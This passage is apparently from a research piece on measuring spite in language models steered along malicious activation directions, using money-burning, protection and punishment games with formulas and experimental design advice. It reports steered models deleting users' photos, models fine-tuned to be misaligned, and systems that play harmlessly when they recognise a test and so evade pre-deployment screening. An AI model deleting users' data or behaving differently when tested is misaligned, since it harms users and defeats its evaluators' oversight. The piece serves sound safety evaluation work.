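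The cost has to vary because a preference that appears when acting on it is free may vanish when acting on it costs something. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found this pattern for favouritism in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Earlier experiments had reported that an arbitrary group label strongly affects how models share points, but giving points away cost the models nothing in any of those experiments. When models could keep the points for themselves, the label's effect collapsed in every model that had shown it. A malicious vector might likewise make a model destroy money when doing so is free but not when it costs anything.

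Varying the damage as well separates three effects of steering that a burning rate mixes together. Let c be the cost and D the damage, and let m and n again be the values the model places on a point of its own and a point of the other player's. Under the earlier formula for imperfect choosers, the log-odds of burning (the logarithm of the chance of burning divided by the chance of not burning) are

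log-odds = a − (m/τ)c − (n/τ)D

A regression on cost and damage estimates both slopes. Dividing the damage slope by the cost slope gives w, because the noise level τ cancels. If the log-odds of burning fall by 0.2 for each extra point of cost and rise by 0.06 for each extra point destroyed, then w = 0.06 / (−0.2) = −0.3. The constant a captures anything that makes the model more likely to burn regardless of the payoffs, such as a tendency to press the button.

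Suppose a selfish model can pay 10 to reduce another player's payoff by 50, and does so 12% of the time. Steering could raise this rate to 73% in any of three ways.

| What steering changes | Pay 10 to destroy 50 | Pay 20 to destroy 50 | Pay 10 to destroy 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (selfish model) | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| The model likes the burning option itself | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| The model values the damage (w = −0.3) | 73% | 27% | 20% |
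| The model stops minding its own losses and faintly dislikes the other player | 73% | 73% | 55% |

Only the model that values the damage burns much less both when the cost doubles and when the damage shrinks. All three steered models would look equally spiteful in a test with one cost and one amount of damage.

With an open model, researchers can read the probability of each option directly. Zhang and colleagues did this for gifts. Saponara and colleagues did it for the nine options on each item of the Social Value Orientation slider, which gives a distribution of possible scores rather than a single angle.

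Protection trials extend the scale above zero. A model with w = 0.3 should give up as many as 15 of its own points to save 50 of the other player's. *HarvestBench* (2026) similarly tests whether a model will pay to avoid killing an animal when it can see both the animal and the price. Earlier benchmarks mostly recorded what models say about animals.

As steering along the malicious direction gets stronger, the model should pay less to protect another player's points. If it stops paying for protection but never pays to destroy points, steering has made it callous; if it goes on to pay for destruction, steering has made it spiteful. Protection trials also help measure the effect of steering in the opposite direction, because an ordinary chatbot that never destroys points can still become willing to pay more to protect them. A model may treat failing to save points differently from destroying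 them even when the payoffs are the same, so researchers should estimate w separately for the two kinds of trial before combining them.

### Directions for comparison

Almost any strong steering vector changes what a model chooses. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of their emotion vectors in two ways, both as a share of the possible range. The first averages the size of the changes, ignoring their sign. The second averages the signed change, which is positive if the choice moves in the direction expected of people feeling that emotion and negative if it moves the opposite way. In Llama-3.2-1B with written reasoning, emotion vectors moved choices by 39% of the range on average, and random vectors moved them by 40%. The average signed change was 6% for the emotion vectors and less than 1% for the random ones. Random vectors moved choices about as far as emotion vectors in the other models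 too, so a test of spite has to measure the signed change.

The test also needs many random directions, each tried individually. Tagliabue and colleagues first compared their pain vector with ten random directions pooled. On five buttons that offered relief from pain but also did harm, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose harm significantly more often under the pain vector than under the pooled directions. But when they tried 100 random directions individually, 22 had at least as large an effect as the pain vector across those buttons. More trials with the pooled directions wouldn't have revealed this, because the variation was between directions. In four comparisons that offered no relief, at most 5 of the 100 matched the pain vector.

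A simple test uses the rank of the malicious direction:

p = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well) / (1 + number tried)

If 22 of 100 random directions have at least as large an effect as the malicious direction, p is 23/101, or about 0.23. If 5 do, p is about 0.06. With ten random directions, p cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, while with 100 it can be as low as about 0.01.

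Random directions of the same length as the malicious vector may still be too weak a comparison, since activations tend to vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most. Researchers could build a stricter one by shuffling the labels on the evil and harmless answers before averaging their activations, then scaling the resulting vectors to the same length. These vectors come from the same text but represent no consistent trait.

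Adding an altruism direction should make the model pay more for protection. Subtracting it should reduce those payments but shouldn't produce burning if the other end of the direction is selfishness. If subtracting it produces as much burning as adding the malicious vector, the malicious vector may have no special connection with spite.

The test should also include a direction for something unpleasant but not malicious, such as sadness. In the button experiments, when the alternative was to do nothing, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the user's photos in 59% of trials with a sadness vector and 75% with a pain vector. When the alternative was to turn on a lamp, it deleted them in 10% of trials with sadness and 83% with pain. Sadness could therefore look like malice in a burning game if the only alternative to burning is to do nothing. Some trials should offer a harmless action at the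 same cost, such as changing the colour of the game board.

Researchers should test several steering strengths and both orders of the options. Tagliabue and colleagues found that at half their usual strength most choices stayed close to unsteered ones, and at 1.5 times the usual strength the pattern reversed when the buttons switched positions. Researchers should choose the layer and the range of strengths using separate material, because trying many settings on the burning game and reporting the best one could make even an ineffective direction look effective.

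### Confusion that looks like spite

Suppose an unsteered model burns in 2% of trials and also makes 2% of the pointless payments. Steering damages it so that 40% of its answers are random choices between the two options. The burning rate becomes

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% = 21.2%

Burning increases tenfold with no spite involved. Pointless payments also rise to 21.2%, which shows that random answers could explain the increase. If burning had risen to 40% while pointless payments stayed at 2%, random answers couldn't explain the increase.

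Researchers should also ask the model to state both players' final totals under each option, at every steering strength. This check matters more for some models than others. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models both answered every simple two-option question correctly. Under the pain vector, the 32-billion-parameter model still answered 99.6% correctly, but the 72-billion-parameter model answered only 76.5% correctly.

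A model may answer such questions well without expressing a preference. Tagliabue and colleagues asked which of two buttons would be better to press and which would be worse. The unsteered model always gave different answers to the two questions. The steered 32-billion-parameter model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, and it never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse. The vector seems to make the model name the harmful button whatever the question is, which weakens the case that it chose the harmful deletion 94% of the time out of spite, or even a general attraction to destruction.

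A burning game can include the same check. In half the trials, the model names the option to carry out, and in the other half, it names the option to rule out. A spiteful model should rule out leaving the money alone, while a model that merely tends to name the harmful option will name burning in both halves.

Steering can also make a model give up its own resources more readily, whatever the purpose. Another pair of buttons let the model help the user by giving up some of its own access to tools. It did so in 65% of unsteered trials and 76 to 100% of steered ones, including those with random directions. That increase alone isn't enough to show altruism, because a model steered this way will give up resources for many things, including pointless ones.

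### What five explanations predict

The table gives the pattern each explanation predicts when researchers steer along a malicious direction.

| Explanation | Burning | Effect of a higher cost | Effect of less damage | Pointless payments | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile wording only | No change | No change | No change | No change | Trait scores rise |
| Acting out a villain | Rises | Burning may fall | Burning may fall | Little change | Burning fades when the game has no story |
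| Confusion | Moves towards 50% | Little effect | Little effect | Rise about as much as burning | The model gets the payoffs wrong |
| Indifference to payoffs | Moves towards 50% | Little effect | Little effect | Rise about as much as burning | The model gets the payoffs right |
| Negative weight on the other's payoff | Rises at low prices | Burning falls | Burning falls | No change | Burning persists in new wordings, and payments for protection stop |

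Here, indifference to payoffs means that neither player's points affect the model's choices, whereas the other player's points still affect the choices of the model in the last row of the earlier table.

The hardest explanation to separate from a negative weight on the other player's payoff is that the model is acting as a villain. A model playing a villain who dislikes waste may stop burning when the price rises, just as a spiteful player would. Researchers can test whether the choices depend on cues that call for a villain. One version of the game could tell a story about a rival gardener, and another could show only a table of payoffs with options labelled X and Y. If steering increases burning only in the story version, acting is the better explanation.

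Wording can change how much models punish, even without steering. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave the same costly sanction four names: deduction, fee, points and punishment. The models' tendency to punish people who contributed more changed considerably with the wording, and it changed direction between models of different sizes. Each wording of a burning game therefore needs its own unsteered baseline. Researchers should also count each scenario once when they calculate uncertainty, however many times they sample it, because fifty answers to one wording provide little evidence about other wordings.

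### Steering against malice

If an unsteered chatbot never burns another player's money, steering can't reduce its burning, so researchers first have to make the model spiteful. They could do this with a persona, provocation or fine-tuning.

A persona prompt is the easiest way to make a model play spitefully, but the model may refuse the role, as Gemma did in one of the examples from Gilg and colleagues. Steering would then partly affect the model's willingness to play a villain. If steering against malice brings the refusal back, the model stops burning other players' money even though the character's attitude to those players hasn't changed.

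A test can provoke the model instead of telling it to be cruel, but insults may not be enough. Tagliabue and colleagues used 140 conversations in which a user had manipulated, insulted or dismissed the model. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the user's photos in 560 choices. They note that deletion is an extreme option and that the model might still choose milder ones. Taking points from the model in the game, then offering it a small reprisal that uses few of its own points, would be more likely to produce a usable baseline.

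Fine-tuning gives researchers the most control. They could use the method that Lu and colleagues applied to GPT-4o to generate training examples for an agent with w = −0.3, fine-tune a model on them, and check whether their estimate of w matches that value. But training doesn't always instil the intended preference. Lu and colleagues trained one agent to care only about its own payoff, and it accepted 56% of the time in ultimatum games. A selfish player should always accept if rejection always leaves the responder with less, as in the standard game.

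Researchers should train a spiteful model made this way on one set of games and test it on different ones. Otherwise it may only have memorised when to choose "burn". They should also check what else the training changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, and they warn that common evaluations can misclassify a loss of ability as misalignment.

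There is some reason to expect one direction to work across several fine-tuned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier research that found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models and changed the models' behaviour by intervening on those directions. The study itself traced these directions to attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. But research on such models uses harmful examples like bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which are not about spite. The sadist that Gilg and colleagues trained also suggests that a vector from the original model may fail to suppress spite added by training, so the test should also include a vector from the fine-tuned model.

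Steering against malice works if w returns to about zero or above while the model still avoids losing its own points. Suppose the fine-tuned model starts with a cost slope of −0.2 and a damage slope of 0.06. If steering changes these to −0.2 and 0, the spite is gone. If steering changes them to −0.05 and 0.015, w is still −0.3, and the model's choices have only become noisier. Its burning rate at a cost of 10 and damage of 50 would fall from 73% to 56%. Someone who looked only at the rate might report this as a partial success. Both removing the direction and steering with a negative k are worth testing.

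### Isolating vindictiveness

Testing for vindictiveness requires scenarios that vary the wrongdoing, the intent behind it and the chance of deterrence while keeping the payoffs the same.

Researchers can start with Sun and Zhang's punishment game, in which the second player takes an extra $15. They could vary wrongdoing by having a lottery give that player the $15 instead. They could vary intent by having the second player take the money either after rejecting a fair alternative or because the rules allowed no other move. They could vary deterrence by either continuing the game with the same player, who learns who imposed the loss, or ending it there and making the loss look like chance.

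An envious model would pay to reduce the second player's money in every version, because that player is always $15 ahead. A model that punishes only to improve later behaviour would pay only when the game continues. A vindictive model would pay whenever the second player had deliberately wronged it, even in a final round where that player never finds out. Before interpreting such a choice, researchers should ask the model whether the game will continue and what the second player will learn, since a model that misses those details may be applying a habit from repeated games.

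If w is −0.35 towards someone who chose to take the money and −0.05 towards someone who had no choice, both in a hidden final round, the difference of −0.30 measures vindictiveness. Both weights need an adjustment for envy because the other player is ahead, but the adjustment is the same for both and cancels out of the difference. Steering along a vindictiveness vector should widen the difference, while steering along a general evil vector should lower both weights, so researchers should report the weights as well as the difference.

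Adding a third player from the wrongdoer's group would show whether the hostility spreads beyond the wrongdoer. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* provides a useful baseline: when one member of a group had misbehaved, models punished only that member in their allocations. If a steered model also pays to harm the wrongdoer's groupmates, the vector is producing group-specific spite and not just revenge.

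It also matters whether the model is the victim or an observer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* includes a version of its punishment game in which the model belongs to a group with players B and C and can pay to remove points from B. A model that pays just as readily when it is an observer as when it is the victim may be enforcing a norm, while one that pays only when it is the victim is more likely to be taking personal revenge.

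### Predicting choices without steering

To test prediction, researchers read the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written or chosen anything. A few hundred scenarios that vary the opponent's behaviour, the setting and the stakes would be enough to start with.

After each scenario, the researchers save the model's state and run separate branches from it. In one branch, the model writes a message to the other player, and a judge gives it a trait score. In the others, the model chooses whether to burn or protect at different costs and amounts of damage, which gives an estimate of w for that scenario. Each scenario then has a projection, a trait score and a w. Because every branch starts from the state saved before the message, the message can't influence the choices.

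The researchers then compare two correlations, one between the projection and the trait score and one between the projection and −w. The minus sign makes higher numbers mean more spite. They should calculate both correlations within each type of prompt as well as across all prompts, because a correlation across all prompts may only reflect differences between the types. For the within-type correlations, they first subtract from each value the average for its type of prompt.

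For models that reason at length, researchers should measure the malicious direction both at the end of the prompt and just before the choice, and report the two readings separately. Lin and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of emotion steering on choices in 18 of 23 models, so the first reading may be a poor guide to the model's state when it chooses. The second may predict the choice better, but by then the model may have already written its decision in its reasoning.

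The projection also needs to be compared with simpler predictors. A classifier given only the text of the prompt could learn that models retaliate when an opponent has cheated them. If, for example, this classifier explains 30% of the variation in w and adding the projection raises that to 31%, the direction would give a monitor almost no information beyond the text. An increase to 45% would be a good reason to read activations. Both predictors need testing on kinds of scenario missing from the classifier's training data, because the classifier could otherwise do well by memorising settings. The preference vector from Gilg and colleagues is another useful comparison, since they learned it from choices rather than from evil text.

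### Noisy choices

A projection can seem to predict text better than choices just because the researchers measured the choices less precisely. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't random error. Random error reduces a correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

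Suppose the projection has a true correlation of 0.8 with both hostile text and spiteful choice. The projection has a reliability of 0.95, the trait score has a reliability of 0.9, and a single sampled choice has a reliability of only 0.4. The observed correlations are

text: 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.9) = 0.74
choice: 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.4) = 0.49

These invented numbers make the direction look much better at predicting words than actions, although it predicts both equally well.

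A significance test doesn't solve the problem. Williams's test compares two correlations that share a variable, here the projection, and accounts for the correlation between the two outcomes. With 100 scenarios and a correlation of 0.4 between trait score and choice, comparing 0.74 with 0.49 gives t = 3.3, which is highly significant. The observed correlations do differ, but the test can't show that noise is the reason.

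The better solution is to measure choices more precisely. If one choice has a reliability of r, the average of k comparable choices has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, the average of fourteen choices has a reliability of 0.90, the same as the trait score. This raises the expected correlation with choice to 0.74, and the apparent gap disappears. Reading probabilities instead of sampling removes one source of noise, but wording is another, so the fourteen choices should use different descriptions. Researchers can estimate the reliability of w by calculating w separately from each half of the trials and comparing the results.

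If a gap remains once the reliabilities match, it is evidence that the direction is more closely related to language than to choice. A gap can also arise when an ordinary model has nearly the same w in every scenario, because there is little variation for even a good predictor to explain. The researchers should therefore report how much w varies within each type of prompt, alongside the correlations.

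### Games as a screen before deployment

Tests of this kind could help regulate AI systems. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose screening these systems with experimental games before companies deploy them in markets and organisations. An evaluator would have the system play several games with different payoffs, roles and descriptions, estimate its preferences from its choices, and check whether those preferences predict its behaviour elsewhere.

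Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in fifty sessions of eighteen scenarios. The model scored 0.67 for guilt about being ahead, compared with 0.24 for people, and close to the human level for envy. Its choices hardly responded to the payoffs, and Chen, Hansen and Lu call such assistants "nice but naïve". Fine-tuning GPT-4o to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way raised its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules from 0.22 to 0.84. The training didn't reduce its tendency to make up facts, so the change learned in games carried over to only some of its other behaviour.

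Developers who passed such tests and disclosed how they trained their systems would receive some legal protection if a system later caused harm. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand independent tests. A certificate would cover one version of a model with particular instructions, tools and powers, and would lapse if any of these changed.

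The listed games include trust, ultimatum, public goods and pricing games, but none in which a player can pay to destroy an innocent player's money. A mildly spiteful system could therefore appear merely selfish in most of them. Adding a money-burning game with several prices would fill that gap with little extra work.

A developer could try to cheat by adding a layer that recognises well-known games and plays them fairly. Chen, Hansen and Lu suggest keeping the exact payoffs and descriptions secret until the test, and treating fair play that ignores the payoffs as a warning sign. That sign would be less useful in tests for spite, because an honest and harmless system would also refuse to burn the other player's payoff at any positive price.

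If a malicious direction's projection predicted w, an evaluator could look for a high projection in a system that plays harmlessly when it recognises a test. This would require access to the model's activations, whereas Chen, Hansen and Lu's proposal needs only controlled access to the model's answers. Regulators would have little reason to demand the extra access unless the projection had already predicted costly harm better than a text-only classifier.
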